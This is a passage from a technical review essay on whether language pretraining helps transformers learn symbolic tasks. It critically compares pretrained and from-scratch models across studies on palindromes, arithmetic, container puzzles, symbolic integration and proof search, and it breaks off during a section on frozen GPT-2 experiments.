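# Does pretraining on natural language help transformers learn unrelated symbolic tasks?

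## The claim and how it can be tested

Pretraining means training a model on a large general dataset before training it on the task of interest. Language models are pretrained on text, and researchers agree that this helps with text tasks. Since around 2021, many researchers have also started from pretrained language models for tasks unrelated to prose, such as adding numbers, matching strings and controlling simulated robots. They usually argue that the model learns something from text that carries over to these tasks. The alternative is to start from random weights and train only on the task.

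*What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?* (Madasu and Srivastava, 2022) compares two copies of BERT, a 12-layer language model that Google published in 2018, on recognising palindromes such as "a W X X W a". The copies have the same architecture, split their input into tokens in the same way and train on the same labelled strings, at most 10,000 of them. One starts from weights pretrained on English text and the other from random weights. Only the pretrained copy learned the task. English prose contains next to no palindromes made of random letters, so memorised answers cannot explain the gap. Several other explanations are possible, and telling them apart takes more than one kind of experiment.

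### How a transformer works and learns

BERT is a transformer, a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens. Tokens may be words, pieces of words or single characters, depending on the tokenizer, the program that splits the input. The split matters a great deal for numbers, because a tokenizer built for English may divide them inconsistently. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, 2021) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits 132 into "1" and "32" but 232 into "23" and "2", so the model has to work out how many digits each token stands for. The model represents each token with an embedding, a learned vector (768 numbers long in the standard BERT). Position embeddings, or something similar, add information about where the token is in the sequence.

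A stack of similar blocks then transforms these vectors. Within a block, the attention layer moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a matching score against every token it may draw on, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of those tokens' vectors. Several of these computations, called attention heads, run in parallel. The feedforward layer processes each position separately. Layer norm brings each vector to a standard size and then multiplies it by a learned scale, which sets how large the next layer's inputs are.

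A model's weights are first drawn at random, in GPT-2's case mostly from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. This is called random initialisation, and training that starts from it is called training from scratch. Language pretraining adjusts the random weights in one of two ways. In next-word training, which produced GPT-2, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. In masked-word training, which produced BERT, some tokens are hidden and the model fills them in from the context on both sides. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on the task of interest, usually with a new output layer. Researchers sometimes keep most of the weights fixed during fine-tuning, and layers whose weights are fixed are called frozen layers.

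### The argument in steps

The case for starting from a language model on a symbolic task (a task on numbers, strings or formal expressions whose correct answer follows from a rule) runs like this:

1. Predicting text well requires general operations, such as copying a name that appeared earlier, comparing two words, keeping track of position, and matching an opening bracket with its closing one.
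2. Training stores these operations in the weights, in a form that does not depend on the particular words.
3. A new task can reuse them, provided that training on the task brings its symbols into a form the stored operations accept.
4. A pretrained model therefore needs fewer examples than an untrained one, or reaches a better solution.

To recognise a palindrome, a model must find, for each letter, the one equally far from the other end and check whether the two are the same. A model that can already do both only has to learn to combine these skills, while a model that can do neither must learn them from yes/no labels alone.

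Copying is the best-documented case for the first two steps. Researchers have found induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. For this reason, *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) treats copying and retrieval as basic operations. It also raises the possibility that training on billions of tokens of varied text may give a model algorithmic abilities it would never develop from the target task alone. *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel et al., 2021) proposes a bolder hypothesis, that attention layers trained where data is plentiful learn features useful for arbitrary sequences, including images and proteins.

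An earlier version of the argument is based on the content of text instead of operations. Rytting and Wingate (2021), in *Leveraging the Inductive Bias of Large Language Models for Abstract Textual Reasoning*, reason that text reflects how objects, containers and places behave, so a model trained on text should more easily learn symbolic tasks that resemble the world. If pretraining helps because of content, it should help with tasks about balls in boxes but do little for strings of random letters, whereas if it helps because of operations, it should help with both.

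Even if every step holds, the argument does not show that the pretraining data must be natural language. It requires only data that force a model to copy, compare and keep track of information, and computer code or the output of a short program might also do that. The argument also implies that the symbolic task differs from text only in subject matter, so the two are not wholly unrelated.

Researchers usually state the conclusion in terms of inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the same data. Suppose every non-palindrome in a small training set happens to differ in its first and last letters. A model could score perfectly on that set by learning the full rule or by checking only those two letters, and its inductive bias determines which it does. The term normally describes things a designer fixes in advance, such as an architecture or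 a way of penalising complex solutions, and Madasu and Srivastava acknowledge that they "stretch" it to cover the effects of pretraining. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, speak of "soft inductive biases". "Soft" fits because further training can overwrite pretrained weights but not an architecture.

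If "inductive bias" is stretched to include any starting weights that change the outcome, then showing that pretraining "provides a useful inductive bias" shows little more than that pretrained weights beat random ones. The more substantive claim is that the bias consists of reusable operations learned from language. Random weights also provide a bias in this broad sense, so a comparison with random initialisation compares one bias with another. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only the input and output embeddings of randomly initialised transformers and still got models that add decimal numbers, do modular arithmetic and check whether brackets balance.

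### Four meanings of "help"

Papers that report a benefit from pretraining measure different benefits. The benefit may be higher final accuracy after training has converged on all the available data. It may be better sample efficiency, meaning that the model needs fewer training examples to reach a given accuracy. It may be convergence in fewer training steps, which differs from sample efficiency because a model can train on the same examples many times. Or it may be better generalisation beyond the training range, such as to inputs longer than any seen in training (length generalisation).

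Pretraining can speed up learning without improving final accuracy. Nogueira and colleagues trained T5, a language model that reads one sequence and writes another, on sums of numbers with up to 60 digits. Models with and without pretraining both reached 100% accuracy, but the pretrained ones needed about a tenth as many examples. No model saw an example twice, so fewer examples also meant fewer training steps. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-2 a small logic task on bit strings with its attention and feedforward layers frozen, once at their pretrained values and once at random ones. Both versions solved the task perfectly, but the pretrained one took roughly a fortieth as many steps.

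Pretraining can reduce the number of examples a model needs without helping it generalise to cases missing from its training data. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), Zeng, Griffiths and Lake trained GPT-2-sized models, with and without pretraining, on single-digit arithmetic that excluded zero as an operand or as the whole answer, then tested them on problems with zero. Neither model could do these problems. Once the training set included some examples with zero, the pretrained model needed on average 48.5% fewer of them to match the other model.

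Reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, has separate names for several measures of transfer. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, lists final performance, the time to reach a threshold and the "jumpstart", or initial performance, and warns that comparing methods by only one of them may bias the evaluation. The jumpstart matters less for symbolic tasks with a randomly initialized output layer, because the model starts near chance whether or not it was pretrained.

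The result also depends on whether the comparison counts the pretraining itself. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) distinguishes weak transfer, which ignores the earlier training, from strong transfer, which counts it. Comparisons between language models and random weights nearly always measure weak transfer. That is fair for someone who downloads a finished model for free, but less fair as a measure of learning efficiency. The pretraining run of Zeng and colleagues processed about 48 billion tokens and reduced the number of sums needed in later training by some hundreds at most.

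### Rival explanations

Suppose a pretrained model does beat its untrained twin, on whichever measure. Four explanations compete with the one about reusable operations.

The least interesting explanation for a benefit is that pretraining leaves the weights at a better scale. Transformers are sensitive to the size of their initial weights. If the vectors that enter an attention layer are too large, the attention weights can pile up on a single token, and the error signal that drives learning nearly vanishes. Pretraining might fix this without teaching the model anything useful for a new task. One can test this by replacing the pretrained weights with random ones of the same scale. In *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, Wu, Li and Liang (2022) took a model pretrained on artificial data, computed the mean and standard deviation of each weight matrix, and drew new random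 weights with the same statistics. Averaged over six tasks, this recovered 39% of the benefit of language pretraining. Lowering only the starting scale of the layer norms in front of the attention layers recovered 21%. Most of the six tasks involve ordinary language, such as summarising news, so the percentages may not carry over to palindromes or sums, but they are too large to ignore.

Shinnick and colleagues similarly tested small models pretrained on program-generated sequences by shuffling the weights within each layer, which preserves their values but scrambles their pattern. A sorting task kept part of its gain after the shuffle, while addition was highly sensitive to it. The scale of the weights therefore seems to explain some of the benefit on some tasks. The rest is not necessarily due to structure, because a better recipe for random weights might recover more of the benefit, as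 Wu and colleagues concede.

Another possibility is that the from-scratch model is a weak opponent. BERT has about 110 million parameters, and 10,000 strings are very few for a network of that size with no prior training. Madasu and Srivastava therefore tried untrained models of 42, 29, 11 and 4 million parameters. The middle sizes did better than the full-sized one, though still significantly worse than the pretrained model. That reply deals with size only. Learning rate, position encoding and training method can all handicap a baseline too, and Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, show by how much. One of their tasks is ListOps, in which a model evaluates nested operations on lists of digits:

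| Model | Accuracy on ListOps |
| --- | --- |
| Pythia 70M (a small language model), random weights | 41.2% |
| Pythia 70M, pretrained on text | 43.1% |
| Another transformer, trained from scratch | 47.9% |
| The same transformer, first pretrained on the task's own inputs | 61.5% |

Pythia beats its twin but loses to a transformer that never saw any text, though Pythia was at a disadvantage because it had to adapt to a new, character-level tokenizer. The transformer, shown in the last row, first learned to fill in hidden tokens of the ListOps training set and then learned the task, with no outside data. So a comparison of identical twins can show that pretraining helped that network, but not whether text is the best starting point.

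Web text is full of price lists, code, homework help and puzzles, so a model that adds well after pretraining may have already practised addition there. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) counts how often each integer of fewer than seven digits occurs in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte training corpus, to measure how such counts affect performance on arithmetic. An experimenter can try to avoid the problem by choosing a task that text hardly covers. Nogueira and colleagues trained T5 to add in base 19 from 1,000 examples, and the pretrained model reached 97.6% accuracy while the version without pretraining reached 0%. This result rules out memorised sums but not a memorised procedure, because adding column by column and carrying works the same way in every base.

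The other approach is to clean the text. Zeng and colleagues turned numbers below one million into words, then discarded every document that still contained mathematical symbols, which left 45.1% of the collection. Their model was pretrained on this cleaned text, so practice on written sums cannot explain its head start with zero. But the cleaned text still contains phrases like "one hundred percent" and "fifty dollars", as well as common dates and times, and a model can learn a fair amount about numbers from those.

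The same problem rules out the mathematical successes of the leading AI models in 2025 and 2026 as evidence, because their makers trained them on code and mathematics as well as prose. Zeng and colleagues note that, as far as outsiders can tell, the training data of such systems resembled the test problems in kind and difficulty, and that openly documented theorem provers get much of their strength from increasingly large sets of formal proofs. Isolating the effect of language would require comparing such a model with one that had the same mathematical training but no prose, and nobody has published such a pair at that scale.

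Finally, the task may be more closely related to language than it seems, because its inputs still resemble language. Rytting and Wingate pose their symbolic problems as English sentences. In one, a bin contains a ball and a snake, somebody moves a quilt, and the model has to describe the final state. When random strings replaced the nouns, the share of exactly correct answers from one of their models fell from 79% to 44%. Even the addition problems given to T5 took the form "What is 52 plus 148?" A cleaner design replaces the input layer. Lu and colleagues passed bits, image patches and amino acids to GPT-2 through a newly trained input layer, so the model received no English tokens.

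### The share of the gap closed

Several of these checks end with a model that lands somewhere between random initialisation and language pretraining, and it helps to express where. The usual measure is the share of the gap closed:

share = (score with some initialisation − score from random weights) ÷ (score with language pretraining − score from random weights)

Suppose a model scores 40% on a task starting from random weights, 90% after pretraining on language, and 70% after pretraining on sequences from a simple program. Pretraining on the program's sequences then closes (70 − 40) ÷ (90 − 40) = 60% of the gap between random weights and language pretraining. A share of 0% means it did no better than random weights, and 100% means it did as well as language pretraining. The share can also be negative or exceed 100%.

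The ratio depends on how well the from-scratch baseline is tuned. If better tuning raises the from-scratch model's score to 60%, the same third copy closes only (70 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or a third of the gap, even though its own score hasn't changed. The ratio also doesn't show how large the gap is. The best artificial pretraining data that Wu and colleagues tried closed 55% of the gap on a reading comprehension test and 49% on a chemistry task. The reading comprehension gain was 33 points of accuracy, but the chemistry gain was only 1.9 points out of a total gap of 3.9, so one point of noise there would move the share by about 26 percentage points.

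## Comparisons of fine-tuned models with models trained from scratch

The simplest experiment is to train the same network on the same task twice, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones, and compare the results. Researchers have done this with short strings, puzzles written in English, calculus and, more recently, proof search. The pretrained network usually does better, by a margin that depends on the task, the amount of data and, more than some of the studies recognize, how carefully the researchers set up the one trained from scratch.

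### Nineteen tasks on numbers and strings

The palindrome test is one of 19 tasks on which Madasu and Srivastava compared pretrained and untrained copies. Eight tasks are about numbers, such as telling whether 4210 is odd or finding the median of a list. Two ask whether a string fits a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns. The expression `AA*BB*CC*DD*EE*` matches a run of a's followed by runs of b's, c's, d's and e's. The other nine are about strings and include palindromes, anagrams, isograms (strings with no repeated letter), tautonyms (strings made of the same half twice), the length of a string, and whether a string of bits has as many ones as zeros. A program drew the numbers and letters uniformly at random, so the examples contain no everyday knowledge that a model could use. In every task the model picks one answer from a short list, usually of two or ten.

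Madasu and Srivastava compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch for four architectures. Three are transformers: the standard 12-layer BERT, a 24-layer BERT, and DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. The fourth, ELMo, is an older language model built from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time. They trained each model on sets of 10 to 10,000 examples and averaged the results of five or ten runs per size. For each task and architecture, they also tested whether the gap between the pretrained model and the one trained from scratch was larger than chance would produce.

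| Tasks | Architectures with a significant gap (p below 0.05) |
| --- | --- |
| Palindromes, anagrams, isograms, tautonyms, number of distinct characters, equal ones and zeros, arithmetic with number words ("four/2") | All four |
| Odd, even, matching a number to the word "odd" or "even", plain arithmetic, mean, median, string length | Two or three |
| Mode (the most common number in a list), both regular expressions | ELMo only |
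| Vowels only, most frequent character | None |

For the standard BERT, the gap is significant on 9 of the 19 tasks. The paper's summary, that pretrained models do "substantially better" overall, might suggest many more.

Pretrained and untrained transformers differ most on the four tasks that require comparing characters within or between strings. Untrained transformers never learned palindromes or anagrams, even from 10,000 examples. This fits the idea that pretraining supplies an operation for matching one position against another. On the regular expressions, pretrained models reached perfect accuracy from far fewer examples, but untrained transformers eventually reached it too, so pretraining improved only sample efficiency. With little data, untrained models beat pretrained ones on some of the easiest tasks, including finding the mode and several of the simpler string tasks.

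Pretraining also did not make plain arithmetic learnable. In this task, the model must subtract or divide two numbers of up to 10,000 (872 / 436, for example) and choose a digit from 0 to 9. Every model failed, even with all 10,000 examples. The gap between the two copies of BERT is still statistically significant on this task, even though both failed.

The benefit of pretraining also depends on the amount of training data. Averaged over six of the tasks, the untrained BERT scored 37% with ten training examples. This is about what guessing would score, since four of the tasks have two possible answers and two have ten. A copy of BERT that Madasu and Srivastava had pretrained on film and television reviews also scored at chance level with ten examples, and it was still level with the untrained copy at 640 (43% against 44%). It then pulled ahead, scoring 75% against 50% at 2,560 examples and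 91% against 64% at 10,000. On these tasks, pretraining did not help when there were only a handful of examples, but the pretrained copy scored higher with 2,560 examples than the untrained copy did with 10,000.

The pretrained and untrained models use the same tokenizer, but it may still favor the pretrained one on the anagram task. That task contains strings such as "rGrPJhk-khGrPJr", with no spaces between the letters. A tokenizer built for English splits these strings into pieces, and may split the two halves differently. To compare the halves, a model has to know which letters each piece contains. A pretrained model may have learned some of this from the prefixes and endings that English words share, whereas an untrained one has to learn it from yes/no labels. This objection doesn't apply to the palindrome task, where the letters are separated by spaces.

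#### The control for model size

The smaller untrained models mentioned earlier test whether pretraining helps merely by restraining an oversized network, an effect known as regularisation. If so, a smaller untrained network should do about as well as the pretrained one. Madasu and Srivastava shrank the untrained BERT in steps:

| Parameters | Layers | Attention heads | Length of each token's vector |
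| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 million | 12 | 12 | 768 |
| 42 million | 8 | 8 | 512 |
| 29 million | 4 | 8 | 512 |
| 11 million | 4 | 4 | 256 |
| 4 million | 2 | 2 | 128 |

On average over six tasks, the mid-sized models trained from scratch did best, but they stayed well below the pretrained model. The full-sized BERT trained from scratch was therefore a weak baseline, and the headline comparison with it overstates the gap. Choosing a better size narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

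However, four of the control's six tasks are the character-comparison tasks and a fifth is the median, so it provides little evidence about the tasks where pretrained and untrained models performed similarly. Three of the four steps also changed more than one of depth, width and number of heads. Madasu and Srivastava acknowledge that the test does not definitively rule out regularisation, because pretrained and untrained networks are hard to compare even across sizes. They add that they studied only small and mid-sized models, and that choosing among a few classes may be easier than producing a full answer.

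Test accuracy also does not show why the untrained BERT failed on palindromes. It may have memorised the training strings without learning the rule, which would be a matter of inductive bias in the usual sense. Or it may have failed to fit the training strings because optimisation got stuck, in which case a better training recipe might have helped.

### Containers, rooms and gibberish

Rytting and Wingate had a three-billion-parameter version of T5 write out its answers in words instead of predicting a class label. In the container task, the puzzle about the ball, the snake and the quilt, the model lists the final contents of each container. In the navigation tasks, it reads a description of a map ("The garden is to the west of the kitchen") and either gives a route between two rooms or names the room where a given route ends.

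On the container task, Rytting and Wingate compared the pretrained model with a copy that had not been pretrained. They trained both on 1,000 scenarios with two to eight objects and two or three containers, then ran four tests of 7,200 examples each: new scenarios of the same kind, scenarios with unfamiliar nouns, scenarios with 10 to 19 objects in four or five containers, and scenarios with both changes. They scored answers with BLEU, a machine translation metric based on how many short word sequences an answer shares with the correct one. The pretrained model scored far higher on all four tests, and they write that such models "wildly outperform" those trained from scratch.

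The training settings make this result much less informative than it looks. Both copies trained for 1,000 steps on one scenario at a time, with a learning rate of 0.003. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights, and 0.003 is large for a big transformer. The direction of each step is also noisy because it depends on a single example. A pretrained model can still learn with these settings because it already produces English sentences and only needs to learn what the task requires. The untrained copy had to set three billion weights, starting with the meaning of every token in its vocabulary, from 1,000 short texts that it saw once each. It would have failed on almost any task. The experiment shows that pretraining is necessary under these conditions, which few people would have doubted, but it does not estimate how many examples a properly trained baseline would need.

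#### How far the pretrained model extrapolates

The more interesting results cover only the pretrained model. On the containers task, it still gave the exact answer in a majority of cases with more objects and containers than it had seen in training, up to 19 objects and five containers. Accuracy fell for the longest lists, which Rytting and Wingate attribute to the output being cut short. A more lenient score, which gives credit for each correct statement, fell much less.

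Unfamiliar words did little damage either. A model trained on scenarios built from 36,566 nouns gave exactly right answers 79% of the time on those nouns and 78% on nouns it had not met in training. Rytting and Wingate had expected verbs to confuse it, since people don't write sentences like "The bin contains a dethrone", but accuracy on verbs was 86%. On random strings it fell to 44%, as mentioned earlier, but the lenient score was 96%, against 95% on the training nouns. Most of the model's individual statements were still right, so the drop in exact answers probably reflects slips or cut-off lists more than a failure to track the objects. Both problems are more likely with random strings because they take many tokens to write.

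For navigation, the model trained on maps of three to eight rooms and routes of one to five steps. Within that range it found correct routes 82% of the time, and it also handled larger maps. It failed completely on routes longer than five steps. Sometimes its route was correct except that it stopped one step early. When the task was to name the room at the end of a route, the model was 79% accurate within the training range and handled some longer routes, mainly on maps where the rooms form a single chain.

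Rytting and Wingate suggest that the model struggles to write sentences longer than any it has seen. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the container lists were also longer than any in training and mostly came out right. One difference is that the model can copy the items in a container list from the input, and such lists are common in English prose. A route of six moves is a plan, and text seldom contains strings like "then to the north, then to the north, then to the north". If this difference explains the results, pretraining helped the model extrapolate when the output followed a pattern already common in English. Sampling all route lengths equally in training let the model handle routes of four and five steps, which it could hardly manage with an earlier training set of mostly short routes, but it still failed on longer ones.

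A further experiment combined the tasks by having someone take an object from a container, walk through several rooms and put it down. Models first trained on navigation and containers separately learned the combined task faster, and reached higher accuracy, than models trained on it directly. All of them started from the same pretrained T5, so symbolic training still helped considerably in ways that pretraining on text had not.

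#### The gibberish test

To test whether English itself was helping, Rytting and Wingate replaced every word of their sentence templates with an invented one, but kept the nouns in the slots in English. For example, "The" always became "Xrq" and "contains" always became "sixnqkxb". They argue that if pretraining on English gave no advantage, the model should master both versions at the same pace, since their structure is identical, but it learned the gibberish version more slowly.

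They read this as evidence that language pretraining provides a useful bias, and the argument is sound as far as it goes, since something the model had learned about English words made the English version easier. But the result also suggests that pretraining would help less on symbolic tasks in general. The two versions had the same rules, objects and moves and differed only in wording, so part of what pretraining contributed was an understanding of the wording. That part shrinks as the task looks less like English, and there may be little of it left on a task made of bits or digits.

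It is hard to say how much of pretraining's benefit remained in the gibberish version, because the pretrained T5 was not compared on gibberish with a copy trained well from random weights. The gibberish texts are also longer, since T5's tokenizer needs several tokens for "sixnqkxb" and fewer for "contains". Some of the slowdown might come from this extra length, which would affect any model, and the same comparison would help test that.

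### Symbolic integration from a translation model

Calculus is further from everyday English. In 2019 Guillaume Lample and François Charton showed that a transformer could learn to integrate functions and solve differential equations by translating a problem, written as a string of symbols, into a solution written the same way. They converted each expression to a tree and then to a sequence with each operator before its operands, so 7 + 3 × (5 + 2) became + 7 × 3 + 5 2. Their models needed tens of millions of training examples.

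Noorbakhsh, Sulaiman and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Language Models are Symbolic Mathematics Solvers too!*, tried to reduce that number by starting from a version of mBART, a translation model with about 610 million parameters, that had been trained to translate English into Romanian. Their baseline was the Lample–Charton transformer, with the same number of layers and attention heads and the same vector length as mBART, trained from random weights. They counted an answer as correct if a computer could simplify the difference between it and the reference solution to zero.

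The integration problems were generated by three methods. The forward method invents a function and has a computer algebra system integrate it. The backward method invents a function and differentiates it, so the original function is the answer. The third method builds new problems from known ones using integration by parts. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for the pretrained model and then for the one trained from scratch.

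| Problem type | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples | 1 million examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integration, forward | 20.7 / 6.8 | 58.0 / 53.4 | 87.4 / 79.4 |
| Integration, backward | 62.4 / 40.5 | 79.0 / 67.1 | 92.2 / 83.4 |
| Integration, by parts | 27.5 / 21.6 | 65.4 / 57.7 | 86.3 / 87.4 |
| First-order differential equations | 4.2 / 0.1 | 33.9 / 14.4 | 62.2 / 71.8 |
| Second-order differential equations | near 0 / near 0 | 4.3 / 0.9 | 17.9 / 40.0 |

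Noorbakhsh and colleagues report that pretraining gives comparable accuracy on integration with about 1.5 orders of magnitude less data (roughly a thirtieth), based on their 1 million examples against the 40 to 80 million that Lample and Charton used. This figure is misleading because Lample and Charton's models scored over 95%, while the pretrained models scored 86% to 92%. A baseline without pretraining, also trained on only 1 million examples, reached 79% to 87%, so most of the saving comes from accepting a somewhat lower score rather than from pretraining.

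A fairer method is to estimate how many examples the pretrained model needs to match the model trained from scratch. Interpolating roughly between the columns on a logarithmic scale, mBART matches the from-scratch model's million-example score with about a fifth of the data on backward integration and about half on forward integration. On integration by parts, it saves some data at 100,000 examples and none at a million. These savings are real but far smaller than a factor of thirty.

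Pretraining helped on differential equations when there were fewer training examples, although these are usually cited as the problems that did not gain. With 100,000 examples, the pretrained model scored higher than the model trained from scratch on both first- and second-order equations, and more than twice as high on first-order ones. With a million examples it scored lower on both, and less than half as high on second-order equations. Noorbakhsh and colleagues suggest that differential equations need deeper recursion than translation teaches, but none of their experiments tests this, and it does not explain the pretrained model's lead with fewer examples. The difference in training time may explain the result instead. They trained the pretrained model, mBART, for only 15 passes through the data, but trained the other model until it stopped improving, which took around 100. If mBART was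 still improving after 15 passes on the hardest problems, the comparison understates how well it can do. On integration, mBART did better with less than a sixth of the passes, which strengthens the case for pretraining on that task.

The choice of languages mattered little. The same group fine-tuned nine versions of Marian, a family of smaller translation models, on 100,000 examples per task. Each version had been trained to translate either from English to another language or the reverse. No language pair was best on every task. The best and worst versions differed by less than eight percentage points on every task except forward integration, where French to English reached 50.5% and English to Romanian 38.8%. The paper's abstract reports a "language bias", but its main text concludes that the results do not depend on language. The results support the main text's conclusion, though less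 clearly for forward integration.

Pretraining also helped little when the test problems were of a different kind from the training problems. When models trained on backward problems were tested on forward ones, accuracy fell from 92% to 13% with pretraining and from 83% to 9% without. Pretraining helped most when models trained on integration by parts were tested on backward problems, where accuracy was 35% with pretraining and 20.5% without. When the test contained mostly polynomials, trigonometric functions or logarithms, the pretrained model did better on backward integration but worse on integration by parts and on every set of differential equations. On mostly polynomial second-order equations, it solved 9%, while the model trained from scratch solved 58%.

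### Recent comparisons and a tuned baseline

It is unclear whether the older studies gave the untrained copy a fair chance, and the best recent comparison addresses this doubt. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026) trains models to choose the next step in a proof. Each problem gives a goal and a set of rules in simple English, with invented words for properties ("If Alice is a zorbi, then ..."). Where two rules apply, one leads to the goal and the other to a dead end, and the model has to find out which without writing down any intermediate steps. The difficulty of a problem is its lookahead, the number of steps the model must search ahead to tell the right branch from the wrong one.

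Huang and colleagues trained two language models, Pythia-1.4B, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and the newer Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion, once each from pretrained weights and once from scratch. Each model practised on problems up to a certain lookahead, and this limit rose by one whenever the model answered 98% of recent examples correctly. The researchers searched for the best learning rate and batch size separately for each starting point, because they had found that an untrained model makes little progress at the small learning rates that suit fine-tuning. The untrained Pythia used a batch size four times as large as the pretrained one and a learning rate nearly four times as high. For the untrained Qwen, the batch size was twice as large and the learning rate six times as high.

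The gap remained very large with a tuned baseline. At the same computing budget, Pythia reached lookahead 63 from pretrained weights and 23 from random ones, while Qwen reached 244 and 35. The pretrained models matched the randomly initialized ones with about 53 times less computation for Pythia and 117 times less for Qwen.

By the formula that Huang and colleagues use for computation, the Pythia trained from scratch processed about nine billion tokens before it mastered lookahead 8. Rytting and Wingate's baseline, a T5 trained from scratch with twice as many parameters, processed roughly a hundred thousand. Proof search is a different and probably harder task than moving balls between boxes, but the gap in training tokens is so large that the T5 baseline is almost uninformative.

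Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment starting from checkpoints, copies of Pythia that its developers saved partway through pretraining. After about 2.1 billion tokens of pretraining, the model completed lookahead 8 with an eighth of the computation that a model starting from random weights needed. Checkpoints at 2.1 and 21 billion tokens both stopped at lookahead 27 within a fixed budget, while the checkpoint at 210 billion reached 57. So a small amount of pretraining sped up the early stages, but the harder stages required much more.

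With these checkpoints, the comparison can include the computation used in pretraining, which comparisons of this design normally leave out. The later checkpoint reached lookahead 57 after around 270 billion tokens, 210 billion of them in pretraining and the rest in the fixed budget of training on the task. The untrained Pythia reached 35 after roughly 700 billion tokens of proof problems. On this task, pretraining on text was therefore a better use of computation than further training on the task, even with the pretraining tokens counted. The advantage disappears at shallow lookaheads, where the untrained model completed lookahead 24 after about 190 billion tokens, fewer than the later checkpoint used in pretraining alone.

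Whether pretraining also raises the level a model can finally reach is less certain. Huang and colleagues fitted a curve to the progress of each model:

L = L_max × (1 − exp(−(C / C₀)^k))

Here L is the lookahead reached, C is the computation used, C₀ and k set the shape of the curve, and L_max is the ceiling it approaches. For Qwen, the fitted ceiling is about 324 from pretrained weights and about 120 from random weights. The pretrained run reached a lookahead of 244, so its ceiling is a modest extrapolation. The run from random weights reached only 61, about half its fitted ceiling, and all runs used a single random seed. It is well established here that Qwen learns more slowly from random weights, but the lower ceiling is a plausible guess.

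*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compared pretrained and randomly initialized models on time series forecasting. The pretrained model began to improve much sooner, but the two had similar error after 4,096 training steps.

Other recent comparisons agree with Huang and colleagues, but have weaker baselines or smaller gains. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a model learns to add numbers of up to 16 digits (written in reverse), labels some slightly longer sums itself, trains on those and repeats. Pretrained Llama models with one and three billion parameters reached long sums in fewer rounds than a model trained from scratch. But that model had 14 million parameters, roughly 70 times fewer than the smaller Llama and 200 times fewer than the larger, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining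 from that of size. The larger Llama also did better than the smaller one. In another experiment, the 14-million-parameter model extended itself from 16 digits to 100 with almost no errors, so pretraining sped up progress on a task that could be learned without it.

*DecisionLLM* (2026) reports higher returns from pretrained weights than from random weights in a simulated maze. It used identical training settings for both, a practice that Huang and colleagues found to handicap random weights. Pretraining gave a small gain in *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025), where a model reads a program and predicts how well the program will perform. The rank correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.532 from a pretrained checkpoint of Google's T5Gemma and 0.504 from random weights. Program code has much in common with the text these models pretrain on, so similarity to the pretraining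 data does not guarantee a large benefit.

### What the two starting points leave tangled together

Comparing a fine-tuned model with one trained from scratch measures the total effect of pretraining on one network under one training recipe. Pretrained weights differ from random ones in many ways, so the comparison cannot show which difference produced the gain.

Fine-tuned models may do better partly because they already know the format. *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (2026) fine-tuned a language model to write text plans for how a four-legged robot should walk and push objects. As a control, the researchers trained a smaller model of the same family (about 201 million parameters) from random weights on the same texts, choosing its size by its performance on held-out data. It did much worse than the fine-tuned model. They had expected this, since an untrained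 model has to learn the vocabulary and the text format from limited data before it can learn anything about robots. The same caveat applies to the container puzzles and to the proof problems of Huang and colleagues, whose rules are English sentences, but much less to palindromes.

Pretraining may also help by making models easier to train. *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026) trained GPT-2 to classify small photographs, starting from either pretrained or random weights, and in some runs replaced a share of the correct labels with random ones, which a model can only memorise. The pretrained copy still fitted the training set notably better. The paper describes this as evidence of an effective inductive bias. A simpler reading is that pretrained weights are easier to train whatever the data, which may account for part of the gain on symbolic tasks. Easier training would explain the untrained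 BERT's complete failure on palindromes at least as well as a missing comparison operation would.

The design also doesn't test whether the pretraining data had to be language. The data for Pythia and Qwen included code and mathematics as well as prose, and the released Qwen model had then been trained further. Madasu and Srivastava later pretrained BERT on other material, including computer code, and kept most of the benefit.

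The comparison also does not show which parts of the pretrained network produce the gain. Fine-tuning changes all the weights, and final accuracy cannot distinguish a model that reused its attention layers from one that reused little beyond its embeddings and learned the rest anew.

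## Tests with the transformer's inner layers frozen

To test whether a model reuses its pretrained attention layers, researchers can freeze the attention and feedforward layers and train on the new task only the input layer, the position embeddings, the scale and shift inside each layer norm, and the output layer. Each trained part works on one position at a time, so information can pass between tokens only through attention, whose weights come entirely from pretraining. If such a model learns to compare a bit with another bit five places back, the means of comparing them must already have been in the pretrained weights.

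That argument is sound, but a success shows only that the frozen layers can do the computation given the right encoding of the input, not that they learned it from text. How strongly one token attends to another depends on the vectors that enter the layer, and the trained parts control those vectors. Training can therefore search for an encoding under which the frozen layers happen to do something useful. Random layers might also be able to do the computation, so the result needs to be compared with that of a frozen random network with the same parts trained.

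### The frozen GPT-2

Lu and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind on the 12-layer GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters. For a task on small images, they trained about 106,000 of those parameters, or 0.086%. Roughly 49,000 were in the position embeddings, 37,000 in the layer norms, 13,000 in the input layer and 8,000 in the output layer.

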